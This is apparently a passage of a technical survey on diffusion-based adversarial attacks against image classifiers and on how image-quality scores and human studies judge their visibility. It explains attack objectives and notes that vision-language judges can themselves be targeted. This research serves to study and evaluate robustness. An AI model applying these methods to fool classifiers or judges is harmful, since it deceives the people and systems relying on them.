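Diffusion models set an image's layout early in denoising and its fine detail late. Going back only a few denoising steps therefore preserves the layout, while going back further lets the attack change more but can distort the image badly.

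DiffAttack sets no hard limit on how much the latent or the pixels can change. Instead, it relies on the self-attention penalty, the small number of steps and the diffusion model's tendency to produce natural images. Chen and colleagues describe the result as almost indistinguishable from the original, citing example pictures.

### Two other ways to stay near the original

ACA (Adversarial Content Attack), also from 2023, searches along a manifold in the latent space of a diffusion model. The idea is that codes for plausible photographs lie on or near a surface with relatively few dimensions, much as every place on Earth lies on a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. According to Fazlija and colleagues, ACA maps a photograph onto this surface and moves along it until the classifier fails. Computing the exact gradient would require backpropagating through every denoising step,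 so the attack uses an approximation called the skip gradient. A norm limits how far the code can move, but it doesn't directly limit changes to the colours, shapes and backgrounds in the decoded image.

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2024) describe the same goal in terms of probability. Their attack, which Fazlija and colleagues call AdvPP, draws pictures from the distribution

$$p_{adv}(x) \propto p_{vic}(x \mid y_{target}) \; p_{dis}(x \mid x_{original})$$

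The first factor is high when the classifier's loss for the target label is low. The second is a generative model of acceptable variations on the original image. This model is either trained on transformations that preserve the image's meaning or adapted from an existing diffusion model.

This is closely related to the Carlini and Wagner attack. If the second factor were a bell curve around the original, its negative logarithm would be the squared L2 distance plus a constant, and the most probable image would minimise a classification loss plus an L2 penalty. AdvPP replaces that distance with a learned one. If it learns from transformations that include small rotations, a slightly rotated copy counts as close even though most of its pixels have changed.

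Some pictures are improbable, but none is ruled out. A picture that does not fool the model can also be more probable than one that does, because the two factors trade off. A candidate that scores five times higher than another on the first factor but ten times lower on the second is half as probable. This may help explain why AdvPP succeeded on only 8.1% of images when Fazlija and colleagues attacked a robust ResNet-50, compared with 45.2% for DiffAttack and 42.8% for ACA.

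### NatADiff: no original photograph

Classifiers also make mistakes on unaltered photographs. In an example from Collins and colleagues, ResNet-50 labels a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplough, apparently because vehicles next to snowbanks are usually snowploughs. NatADiff tries to cause such mistakes by adding features of a wrong class to a new picture.

Suppose the true class is "burger" and the target is "banana". At each denoising step, NatADiff replaces the usual noise prediction with

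$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta + \omega(1-\mu)\,v_{burger} + \rho\mu\,v_{both} - s\beta_t\, g$$

v_burger is the difference that the caption "burger" makes to the prediction, and v_both is the difference that "banana and burger" makes. With the standard settings (ω = ρ = 7.5 and μ = 0.2), their weights are 6 and 1.5, so the burger should dominate. The last term uses the gradient g of a classifier's confidence in "banana", scaled to a length of 1, and s sets the term's strength.

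An ordinary classifier doesn't work on very noisy pictures, so NatADiff gives it the current estimate of the clean picture. It also averages the classifier's output over several transformed copies of that estimate. Rotating or cropping a picture tends to stop fine adversarial noise from working, so averaging favours visible banana-like features over noise. For part of the process, the attack puts some noise back and repeats each step so the diffusion model can repair damage.

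NatADiff doesn't have to stay close to an original image, so it can vary the composition, colours and background freely. Only the captions and the low value of μ keep the picture in its intended class. The target can be a random class or the one whose name is most similar to that of the true class.

Collins and colleagues compared these attacks using ResNet-50's gradients. The last column averages the error rates of eight other classifiers, including two robust ones.

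| Pictures | ResNet-50 wrong | Other eight wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| PGD | 99.4% | 7.3% |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 41.6% |
| ACA | 78.8% | 49.6% |
| Direct guidance, random target | 99.6% | 31.4% |
| NatADiff, random target | 96.9% | 51.8% |
| NatADiff, similar target | 99.3% | 64.3% |

Direct guidance also generates a new picture, but it adds the classifier's gradient without a caption that names both classes. Collins and colleagues found that its pictures hardly differ from those the diffusion model makes without an attack, so its perturbation resembles PGD's. Yet the other classifiers got 31.4% of its pictures wrong, compared with 7.3% for PGD. These classifiers probably misclassify many generated pictures even without an attack. If so, part of NatADiff's success comes from using generated pictures rather than from the attack. The comparison doesn't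 include unattacked generated pictures, so it doesn't show how large that part is.

NatADiff's pictures must also still show their true class. Collins and colleagues showed 60 pictures each to 22 people, who saw the true class in 91% of cases, the target class in 7% and neither in 2%. The test used only 148 easily recognised classes out of 1,000, because untrained viewers often can't identify dog breeds and other fine categories. In those categories, it is also hardest to check whether a picture shows the true class or a similar target class.

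### Latent Transfer Attack: changing the compressed image

Latent Transfer Attack (LTA) uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder but skips the denoising. It encodes a photograph, changes the code z and decodes it with D:

$$\min_z \; -\mathbb{E}_t\left[L\big(f(t(D(z))),\, y\big)\right] + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\big(0,\; |x'_i - x_i| - \epsilon\big)$$

The first term raises the classifier's loss, averaged over random transformations t that resize and crop the picture. This helps the attack work on classifiers that prepare their input differently. The second term penalises pixel changes above ε = 16/255. Every ten steps, the attack slightly blurs the change to the code to remove local artefacts.

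The limit of 16/255 is weak because the penalty for exceeding it is small. With λ at 10, exceeding it by 10 levels at every pixel value adds about 0.4 to the objective. Halving the classifier's probability for the correct label lowers the objective by about 0.7, so a change that does both still lowers it. Images within the limit would have a PSNR of at least 24 dB, but the average in attacks on ResNet-50 was 22.3 dB, so at least some images exceeded it. Changing ε from 4/255 to 32/255 barely affected the success rate.

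LTA is much stronger than DiffAttack. Shaar and colleagues report that, with ResNet-50 as the substitute, LTA's success rate averages 88.7% over eight other classifiers, compared with 45.9% for DiffAttack. Both are slow, taking 38 and 68 seconds per picture on the same graphics card, while the fastest pixel attack in the comparison took half a second.

### What FID measures

Papers on generated images often report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of pictures. It passes both sets through an Inception network and treats the features of each set as a multivariate normal distribution. With means m and covariance matrices Σ for the reference set r and the generated set g, the distance is

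$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_r - m_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better. With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 3 give an FID of 2.

FID can show that a set of altered pictures has roughly the right mix of features, but not that any one picture has kept its content, because it never compares an altered picture with its original. If an attack turned every cat photograph in a set into a copy of a different one from the same set, using each photograph once, the FID would be zero.

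The score also depends heavily on the number of pictures, because it uses the covariance of about 2,000 features, which a small sample estimates poorly. NatADiff with random targets scored 66.5 on 2,000 pictures and 201.1 on 150, with the same settings and the same kind of reference photographs. FID values from different papers are therefore rarely comparable. In Collins and colleagues' comparison, even the unaltered photographs scored 58.0, worse than the 51.4 for NatADiff with similar targets.

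Collins and colleagues also measured how closely attacks resemble natural errors by computing FID against a collection of misclassified photographs. NatADiff with random targets scored 77.3, but DiffAttack scored about the same, at 76.8. With similar targets, NatADiff scored 95.9, no better than the 94.7 for the unaltered photographs. These figures give little support to the claim that NatADiff's pictures are especially close to natural mistakes.

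### When the scores disagree

Shaar and colleagues scored DiffAttack, LTA and six pixel attacks on the same photographs, with ResNet-50 as the substitute classifier. The table includes four of the pixel attacks, the autoencoder on its own and a version of LTA that only optimises the code, without the pixel penalty, blurring or random transformations.

| Pictures | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
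| Autoencoder, no attack | 26.0 dB | 0.84 | 0.12 | 35 |
| P2FA (pixels) | 26.9 dB | 0.76 | 0.23 | 121 |
| ANDA (pixels) | 27.0 dB | 0.76 | 0.28 | 100 |
| GI-FGSM (pixels) | 25.9 dB | 0.72 | 0.32 | 96 |
| ILPD (pixels) | 25.0 dB | 0.69 | 0.30 | 115 |
| DiffAttack | 23.3 dB | 0.76 | 0.12 | 49 |
| LTA | 22.3 dB | 0.74 | 0.23 | 97 |
| LTA, code optimisation only | 19.9 dB | 0.61 | 0.37 | 122 |

DiffAttack has a lower PSNR than every pixel attack but the best LPIPS and FID of all the attacks. This is possible because redrawn texture can look natural without matching the original pixel by pixel.

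PSNR can be higher for a flat smear than for realistic texture. For example, a patch of grass might have pixel values with a standard deviation of 20 levels. If a generative model redraws it with the same texture but puts the blades in different places, the old and new values are unrelated. Their difference has a root-mean-square size of 20√2, or about 28 levels, and the PSNR is 19 dB. If the model instead replaces the grass with a flat patch of its average colour, the difference is only 20 levels and the PSNR rises to 22 dB.

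LPIPS penalizes the redrawn grass less because each of its features responds to an area rather than a single pixel. FID hardly changes as long as the image set contains about the same amount and variety of grass. The scores are reversed for pixel attacks, which leave every blade in place but add a pattern that ordinary photographs do not contain.

DiffAttack's LPIPS is also barely higher than the autoencoder's without an attack, so the compression alone may account for much of the distance.

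LTA uses the same type of autoencoder, but its LPIPS and FID are about twice DiffAttack's. Without its extra safeguards, LTA did worse than all six pixel attacks on all four scores. This is strong evidence that some changes to the code decode to unnatural images. In a test where eight participants saw one picture at a time, they took 19% of LTA's pictures for originals, compared with 57% of DiffAttack's and 91.5% of the unaltered photographs.

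Shaar and colleagues emphasise that LTA's changes are spatially coherent and mostly coarse. Coarse changes are harder for a defence to filter out than fine ones, but people often see them more easily.

### Common faults

Faulty images from the diffusion attacks seldom look noisy. Fazlija and colleagues found most of the faults below in attacks on a robust classifier, which may have required larger changes than an ordinary classifier would.

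- **Over-smoothed texture.** DiffAttack can leave skin, fur or foliage unrealistically smooth. Both the autoencoder and the denoising steps tend to discard fine detail, and the self-attention penalty does not insist on getting it back.
- **Damaged lettering.** DiffAttack often makes substantial changes to text. Each position in Stable Diffusion's compressed grid stands for a block of 8 by 8 pixels, and four numbers can't record every thin stroke in it.
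- **Altered background.** AdvPP sharpens edges and deforms background objects, and DiffAttack mostly changes edges in the background. A model that has learned to preserve a picture's meaning may treat a bent railing behind a dog as unimportant.
- **A different object or scene.** ACA often produces a new picture that only vaguely resembles the original, with an abstract main object and less detail behind it. NatADiff can show both classes at once, or replace the burger with a banana.

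### Natural does not mean unchanged

A generative model can still produce ordinary adversarial noise. When Collins and colleagues averaged ResNet-50's predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each image, the success rate of direct guidance fell from 99.6% to 35.2%, close to its success rate on other classifiers. Most of the attack's effect on ResNet-50 therefore came from a fragile perturbation rather than from new content. DiffAttack's success rate fell from 92.5% to 73.9%, and that of NatADiff with similar targets fell only from 99.3% to 96.6%.

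Limiting the size of the change to the code does not limit what people see either. A small change Δz changes the picture by roughly JΔz, where J is the matrix of rates at which each pixel value changes with each number in the code. If one direction in the code changes the pixels by 2 levels per unit and another changes them by 40, a budget of one unit allows both an invisible change and an obvious one. Fixed limits on activations have the same problem. Fazlija and colleagues note that limits on the code keep a picture near the set of natural images, not near its original in pixels. Their raters found the pictures from DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP less real than untouched photographs.

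Automatic scores can improve while the images lose their original class. Collins and colleagues raised NatADiff's μ from 0 to 0.5, which gives more weight to the caption with both classes. The average success rate rose from 52.1% to 69.5%, and FID against ordinary photographs improved from 67.7 to 61.7. But at high values of μ, some pictures contained both objects and others only the target. A realistic picture of a banana counts as a success if it is still labelled "burger", and it looks natural enough to improve the FID.

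When an attack edits a photograph, people can compare the result with the original. NatADiff generates images without an original, so the formal definition by Fazlija and colleagues, which requires one, does not apply. The remaining test is whether people see the intended class and find nothing suspicious in the image. Researchers building a robustness benchmark from such images can't simply reuse existing labels, because a caption records only what the model was prompted to generate.

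## Checking the images with quality scores and human observers

Fazlija and colleagues reviewed unrestricted attacks and found that many papers did not evaluate image quality at all, and that others reported only automated scores. These scores are useful for comparing versions of one attack, because software can rate thousands of images without participants. However, they often wrongly predict whether people will notice a change.

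### What each kind of score compares

Full-reference scores, such as PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and the newer TOPIQ, compare an altered image with its original. TOPIQ uses a neural network's representation of the image's content to weight distortions by importance. Full-reference scores are better suited to testing whether two images look the same side by side than whether an altered image arouses suspicion, because they penalise even plausible changes, such as a cream wall turning pale green.

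No-reference scores rate a picture on its own, which is closer to how an inspector who has never seen the original must judge it. But they measure quality rather than tampering, so an untouched but blurry snapshot can score worse than a heavily retouched portrait. An attacker can also target the scores themselves, which *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2023) examines.

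Distribution scores such as FID rate whole sets of pictures rather than individual ones.

Quality scores can also be misleading when comparing different kinds of attacks. In *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?*, Bezirganyan (2023) found LPIPS unsuitable for comparing attacks limited by pixel norms with attacks limited by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far brightness has to move across one picture to turn it into the other.

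### Why an attack needs a different judge

An attack that minimises a score searches for images that are close to the original by that measure, but errors in the score mean that some of these images aren't actually close.

Suppose that a score equals an image's true visibility plus an error, and that the two vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. An attack generates 1,000 random candidates and keeps the one with the lowest score. On average, this score is 4.6 below the mean, but the image's true visibility is only 2.3 below its mean, so half of the apparent improvement is error.

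A second score with independent errors would correctly put the chosen image 2.3 below the mean on average. If the errors of the two scores had a correlation of 0.5, the second score would put it 3.4 below, which still makes the attack look better than it is. This matters in practice because perturbations that Ghildyal and Liu made to fool LPIPS sometimes also fooled DISTS and SSIM. A gradient attack searches far more efficiently than random sampling, so it can find larger errors.

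The score used to judge the images should therefore not be used in making them, and should preferably work on a different principle from any score that was. Choosing an attack's settings by the LPIPS values they produce also counts as optimising LPIPS, even if the attack's objective does not include it.

### A database of rated adversarial images

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) built a public database of 360 adversarial images to find out which quality scores agree with people (*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*). They took 12 ImageNet photographs, cropped them to 299 by 299 pixels, and attacked Inception V3 with six gradient-based methods, including FGSM, BIM, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack, at five strengths each.

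Eighteen people rated the images in a laboratory with controlled lighting and mid-grey walls, after tests of their eyesight and colour vision. The original was always on the left of the screen and the altered image on the right, and participants knew this. They graded the change from 1 ("very annoying") through 4 ("perceptible, but not annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). They sat about seven picture heights from the screen, which is about 65 cm if "picture" means the photograph rather than the monitor. They rated the images over three sessions of up to 20 minutes, with breaks to prevent fatigue.

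Fezza and colleagues then compared the average grades with 15 full-reference scores and three pixel norms. The table gives a selection. Rank correlation measures how closely a score's ordering of the images matches people's, and 1 is perfect agreement. The last column gives the root-mean-square error after a fitted curve converts each score into a predicted grade.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation | Error, in grades |
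|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.28 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.36 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.914 | 0.53 |
| VSI | 0.955 | 0.876 | 0.63 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 | 0.42 |
| L0 | 0.915 | 0.885 | 0.61 |
| L∞ | 0.645 | 0.517 | 1.12 |

Most apparent distortion (MAD) did best. It uses one method for faint distortions and another for obvious ones, which suits a database that contains both. L∞, the norm that most attacks use to limit the perturbation, did worst by a wide margin, probably because FGSM changes almost every pixel slightly, while the Carlini and Wagner attack can change a few pixels a lot.

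Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel norms are unsuitable and that full-reference scores are a solid alternative. Their results support this for L∞ but not for L2, which ranked the images better than 13 of the 15 scores did. L2 tied with PSNR, which is the same norm on another scale. PSNR had a higher linear correlation only because the fitted curve suits its scale better.

The correlations are also high largely because of the choice of images. FGSM's strength, for example, varied by a factor of 200, so any measure that grows with the amount of noise will rank most of the images correctly. All six attacks add noise to pixels, whereas Sen and colleagues compared more varied changes, such as a patch around a cat's eyes and a loss of contrast across the whole picture, and found L2 far less reliable.

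### Choosing the question

Researchers have to choose a human test that suits the claim they want to support. To check that the original label still fits, they should ask participants to name the object. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people sorted photographs overlaid with geometric masks into ten classes, with no time limit, and were right more than 93% of the time at every difficulty level. The original labels still fit, but the test did not measure whether anyone noticed the masks.

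Observers in such a test need a way to decline to answer, because with ten classes, people who recognise nothing will still be right 10% of the time if they have to choose. Borji therefore adds a "Cannot tell" button to separate recognition from lucky guesses.

To test whether a change is invisible, researchers should ask participants to compare the altered image with its original. To test whether it arouses suspicion, they should show participants one image at a time and ask whether someone has modified it. Ratings of how annoying the artefacts are measure something else, since people may notice a change without minding it.

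### Display and viewing time

Showing the original and enlarging the picture both make the test stricter. Borji's interface displays every image at 256 by 256 pixels for all participants, without smoothing, so a CIFAR-10 picture appears at eight times its original width and height.

A short exposure makes changes harder to find. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants saw each face for two seconds, then had ten seconds to score its artefacts from 1 to 5. Each person rated 25 originals and 25 images from each of three attacks. They all used the same room and 27-inch monitor, which makes the results easier to compare, but two seconds may be too short to support a claim about careful inspection. In SCOOTER, the framework by Fazlija and colleagues, participants could take as long as they liked and averaged 6.8 seconds per image.

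### Ratings, yes-or-no answers and pairs

Guessing gives 50% when people choose between an original and its altered copy, but that baseline doesn't apply when they judge one image at a time. Shaar and colleagues asked "Is this image original or modified?" and gave 50% as the chance level. Participants judged 91.5% of the untouched photographs to be original, so an undetectable attack should also score about 91.5%. DiffAttack scored 57%, which is above 50% but far below the rate for untouched photographs.

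Signal detection theory separates the ability to see a difference from the readiness to call a picture altered. It uses H, the share of altered images that people call altered, and F, the share of originals that they call altered:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

A d′ of zero means people cannot tell the two groups apart. If impressions of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, people would pick out the altered image from a pair containing one of each with probability Φ(d′/√2). The table applies this formula to the results of Shaar and colleagues and to those of Zhao and colleagues, whose attack is M-Attack-V2.

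| Attack | H | F | d′ | Expected correct choices in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2, 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 | 73% |
| M-Attack-V2, 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 | 90% |
| DiffAttack | 43% | 8.5% | 1.20 | 80% |
| LTA | 81% | 8.5% | 2.25 | 94% |
| P2FA | 88.5% | 8.5% | 2.57 | 97% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that 58% of their images at 16/255 passed the human check. But participants were reluctant to call any picture altered. By this estimate, if they were shown pairs of one altered and one unaltered picture, they would identify the altered one nine times out of ten. The figures are approximate because both studies were small and pooled all participants' answers.

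People also find it easier to choose between pictures than to score them. Salamati and colleagues based their human-guided search on this observation, and found that different people's choices of the closest images were broadly consistent. Rating scales have the advantage of showing how sure people are, since someone who is mildly suspicious and someone who is certain give the same yes-or-no answer but different ratings.

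### Screening and attention checks

Online participants may be colour-blind, misunderstand the task or click at random. All of these make an attack look less visible than it is. SCOOTER recruits through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and applies these checks:

1. Participants must describe themselves as fluent in English and not colour-blind, and must use a desktop or laptop computer.
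2. They take a colour-vision test with five images and must get all five right.
3. They read an explanation of common edits, then pick the modified picture in six pairs. They need at least five correct answers, which someone who guesses will get about 11% of the time.
4. They rate 106 images in random order from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty are originals, 50 come from one attack and six are attention checks.

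Of the six attention checks, three are badly corrupted photographs that nobody should call real, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who fails two or more is excluded. The modified pictures in step 3 come from an ordinary photo editor rather than an attack, so participants do not learn what a particular attack's images look like.

Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 remained after 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension check, five failed the attention checks and 16 dropped out for other reasons. Everyone who failed the colour test had reported normal colour vision. Some of them had never chosen "I don't see a digit", so they may have been careless rather than colour-blind.

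### Why a non-significant difference proves little

Suppose observers in a small study rate the original images 0.3 points higher on average than the altered ones, with a standard error of 0.25. An ordinary significance test measures how unlikely a gap this large would be if the true difference were zero. The gap is only 1.2 standard errors, so the test finds no significant difference, but this doesn't show that the attack is imperceptible.

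But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a gap of about 0.8 rating points. Under this rule, an attacker could improve the chance of success by recruiting fewer people, because the standard error grows as the sample shrinks.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that people can tell the difference until the data show otherwise. The researcher first sets a margin, which for SCOOTER is 0.2 on the scale from −2 to 2. With D as the average rating of the originals minus that of the altered images, and SE as its standard error, the two one-sided tests (TOST) are

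$$t_L = \frac{D + 0.2}{SE}, \qquad t_U = \frac{0.2 - D}{SE}$$

A large t_L rules out that the altered images look more real than the originals by more than the margin, and a large t_U rules out that they look less real by more than that amount. With 50 participants and a 5% significance level, both values must exceed about 1.68. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval, D ± 1.68 SE, must lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

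The table shows four invented studies.

| D | SE | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.12 to 0.72 | no significant difference | not shown |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.15 | no significant difference | equivalent |
| 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 to 0.19 | significant difference | equivalent |
| 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.23 to 0.37 | significant difference | not shown |

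In the third study, people rate the altered images lower, but by less than the margin. In the fourth, the whole interval lies above 0.2, which shows that the difference is too large to ignore. A failed equivalence test alone would not show this. The first study is inconclusive.

### How many participants an equivalence test needs

A study with a standard error above about 0.12 cannot pass even if both averages are identical, because its interval would be wider than the permitted range. At a standard error of 0.06, an attack with no true difference would pass about 90% of the time, and one with a true difference of 0.1 would pass about half the time. Halving the standard error takes roughly four times as many participants.

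The standard error must also reflect how the ratings were collected. If 50 people each rate 50 altered images, the 2,500 ratings are not independent, because some people are more suspicious than others and some images look odder than others. Fazlija and colleagues therefore fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between people and between images separately, and run the equivalence test on its results.

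The researchers used simulation to choose a sample size of 50. For each of their first three experiments, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and calculated each group's average rating of the originals. These averages had a standard deviation of only 0.026 to 0.036, but each experiment had just 61 to 74 participants, so the groups shared most of their members. Correcting for this overlap gives a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.07. That figure is for the originals' average alone, not for the difference between the originals' and altered images' averages. Fifty people may therefore be too few to confirm that a very good attack passes the test, although they are plenty to detect a bad one.

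### Six attacks on a robust ResNet-50

Fazlija and colleagues used this procedure to test three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks with 346 participants. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of up to 4/255. They used 2,966 ImageNet validation photographs that the model classified correctly with high confidence, that showed a single ImageNet object, and that had no watermarks, filters or other visible edits.

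Each attack was run on all 2,966 photographs, and participants rated only the successful results. SemAdv is the hue and saturation attack by Hosseini and Poovendran, cAdv is the colour attack by Bhattad and colleagues, and NCF is Natural Color Fool.

| Attack | Participants | Success rate | Altered images | Originals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
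| NCF | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

No attack reached equivalence. AdvPP came closest, but its gap was more than five times the margin. The p-value for the upper limit rounded to 1.000 in all six experiments, so the reverse test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would give a p-value below 0.001. That is much stronger evidence that people can see the changes than the failed equivalence tests alone, because failing to reject a hypothesis does not prove it.

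Participants rated the original photographs differently depending on which altered images they were shown with. The originals averaged 1.03 alongside NCF's garish images, but only 0.59 alongside AdvPP's subtler ones. The gap between the originals' average and the altered images' average is therefore a fairer basis for comparing attacks than the altered images' average alone. For example, SemAdv's images had a slightly higher average than ACA's, but ACA had the smaller gap. Participants also took longer in the AdvPP and ACA experiments, about 23 minutes in total instead of 18 or 19, probably because they had to examine every picture more closely.

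AdvPP's lead is also uncertain because the two averages cover different sets of photographs. AdvPP fooled the model on only about 240, and these may have been the ones that needed the smallest changes. NCF's average covers images from almost the whole set, including photographs on which AdvPP failed. A fair comparison would use photographs on which both attacks succeeded.

More complex methods did not always produce more convincing pictures. SemAdv, the simplest of the six methods, had a smaller gap than the newer colour attacks and DiffAttack.

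A later version of the paper adds a seventh study, with 50 more people, of GA-DMI-FSA, a 2023 attack that never uses the target model. The attack uses a group of other models to alter each photograph and is designed to make the smallest change that works. Only 108 of its images fooled the robust ResNet-50, a success rate of 3.6%. These images had an average score of −0.52, compared with 0.49 for the originals. The gap of 1.01 is the smallest of the seven but still fails the equivalence test. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.2, so this study could not have shown equivalence even if the two averages had been identical.

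### Scores that preferred the most obvious attack

Fazlija and colleagues then rated the same images with eight automated measures. Seven of them compare sets of images using features from DINOv2, a newer version of DINO. These include a Fréchet distance (FD), which is FID computed with DINOv2 instead of the Inception network. The eighth is the average TOPIQ score. On each measure, the best attack received five points and the worst received zero.

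| Attack | Gap in human ratings | Successful images, approximate | FD (lower is better) | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 240 | 1,865 | 17 |
| ACA | 1.87 | 1,270 | 793 | 11 |
| SemAdv | 1.98 | 420 | 1,329 | 21 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 1,340 | 696 | 21 |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 910 | 548 | 19 |
| NCF | 2.72 | 2,730 | 147 | 31 |

The Fréchet distance ranked the methods in almost the reverse of the human order. It ranked NCF, whose changes people found most obvious, best by a wide margin, and ranked AdvPP and ACA, which had the smallest gaps in the human study, last.

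The number of images probably explains part of this result. A Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small sets, and NCF had about eleven times as many successful images as AdvPP. The kernel distance, another of the eight measures, has a standard estimate that avoids this bias. It ranked SemAdv first, AdvPP second and NCF third. It also ranked ACA fifth, so correcting for sample size would not make these measures agree with the human observers.

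### Why TOPIQ agreed so weakly with people

Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 full-reference scores with human ratings image by image. TOPIQ was the most consistent, but its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and below 0.14 for the other four attacks, with a slightly negative value for cAdv. SSIM, LPIPS, PSNR and MAD were also among the 15, and none of these four tracked human ratings reliably across the six attacks.

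These correlations are far below those that Fezza and colleagues found, which were above 0.9 for most scores. Several differences between the studies help explain the gap. Fezza's participants saw the original beside each altered image, so they had the same information that a full-reference score uses. SCOOTER's raters saw one image and judged whether it looked modified, and a large change can look natural when the original is absent.

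The images in SCOOTER also varied less, because each attack ran at a single setting. A score with a correlation of 0.95 over a wide range of visibility would drop to about 0.52 if the range shrank to a fifth of its width and the score's errors stayed the same size.

Finally, many of SCOOTER's images had few ratings. NCF's rated images had fewer than two each on average, compared with 18 per image in Fezza and colleagues' study. Averages of so few ratings are noisy, which would hide a good score's agreement with people. This does not explain AdvPP's TOPIQ correlation of only 0.10, because its images had about ten ratings each.

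Human ratings were no better at predicting how well an image fooled other models. Fazlija and colleagues tested every altered image on four ordinary classifiers. The rank correlation between an image's rating and the number of classifiers it fooled was between −0.16 and 0.08 for all six attacks.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes both images and text, so it can follow the same instructions as a human rater. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a prompt based on their participants' instructions and asked it to rate each picture from −2 to 2. Each request contained one picture, and the model returned only a number.

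GPT-4o gave a positive rating to 95.8% of the originals. The table shows how often it gave altered images a negative one.

| Attack | Rated as modified | Average GPT-4o rating | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 94.7% | −1.50 | −1.69 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | −1.41 | −1.67 |
| SemAdv | 89.1% | −0.91 | −1.06 |
| DiffAttack | 88.7% | −1.51 | −1.39 |
| ACA | 61.4% | −0.63 | −1.16 |
| AdvPP | 29.5% | +0.50 | −0.52 |

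GPT-4o consistently flagged four of the attacks but missed most of AdvPP's images. A low rating from GPT-4o is therefore a good reason to reject an attack before paying for a human study. A high rating is weak evidence that the images would pass such a study, because GPT-4o made its largest errors on AdvPP, which people also found hardest to detect.

Newer models may do better, but each needs its own comparison with human answers to the same question. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) used 48,000 human assessments to validate a judge based on Google's Gemini. That judge decides whether an attack on an image generator produced the intended content, so the validation is weak evidence of how well it would spot a faint tint or a bent railing. Vision-language models can also be attacked. Zhao and colleagues designed their perturbations to mislead commercial ones, so an attacker who knows which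 model will judge the images can try to fool both it and the classifier.

### Costs and limits of the human study

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 ($293) per attack, including payments to people who fail the checks. Participants earn £2.70 for an expected 18 minutes. Rating 2,966 images with GPT-4o cost about $4.90 at June 2025 prices. Generating the images can take longer than rating them. ACA takes around two and a half minutes per image, or about 124 hours of graphics-card time for the whole set.

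All seven studies used the same robust target model. Attacks may need larger changes to fool it than to fool an ordinary ResNet-50, and the colour changes were more pronounced than in the sample pictures from the original papers, though those papers may also have shown their best examples. The results do not rule out some of these attacks going unnoticed when used against a weaker model.

The choice of photographs also affects the gap. Fazlija and colleagues removed originals with watermarks, filters or strange colours, which left those that looked more trustworthy. In an ordinary collection, some unaltered photographs would also look suspicious, so an altered one would stand out less.

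Participants were young, with a median age of 29, and people from South Africa were overrepresented. Participants used their own screens, although the instructions asked them to set the brightness to 100% and turn off colour filters.

The participants were also looking for changes. The study's title was "How good are you at detecting modified images?", the instructions described typical edits, half of the ordinary images were altered, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. A content moderator who sees one altered picture among thousands would probably miss more. The gaps therefore show what viewers can detect when they are motivated to look. Estimating how many of these images would get past a moderator would require a test in which altered pictures are rare and viewers aren't told to expect them.

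## Weighing perceptual quality against attack success

An attacker can nearly always make a perturbation harder to see by accepting a lower success rate. A human rating of an attack's images therefore means little without the success rate at the same setting.

### Budget or penalty

With BIM and PGD, the attacker fixes the budget and finds out afterwards how often the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead penalise the size of the change and give the attack loss a weight c. For a target label t, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives this loss as

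$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

Z holds the logits, the scores the network computes before converting them to probabilities. The loss falls until the target's logit exceeds all others by the margin κ, then stays flat, so it provides no gradient for changing the image further.

The right weight c depends on the image. Suppose the penalty for a change of s levels is s². On one photograph, each level closes 2 points of a 10-point gap between the logits, so the attack needs 5 levels. On another, each level closes only 1 point, so it needs 10. With c at 10, the attack stops at 5 levels on both photographs. It succeeds on the first but fails on the second, despite visibly changing it. The attack succeeds on the second only if c is at least 20.

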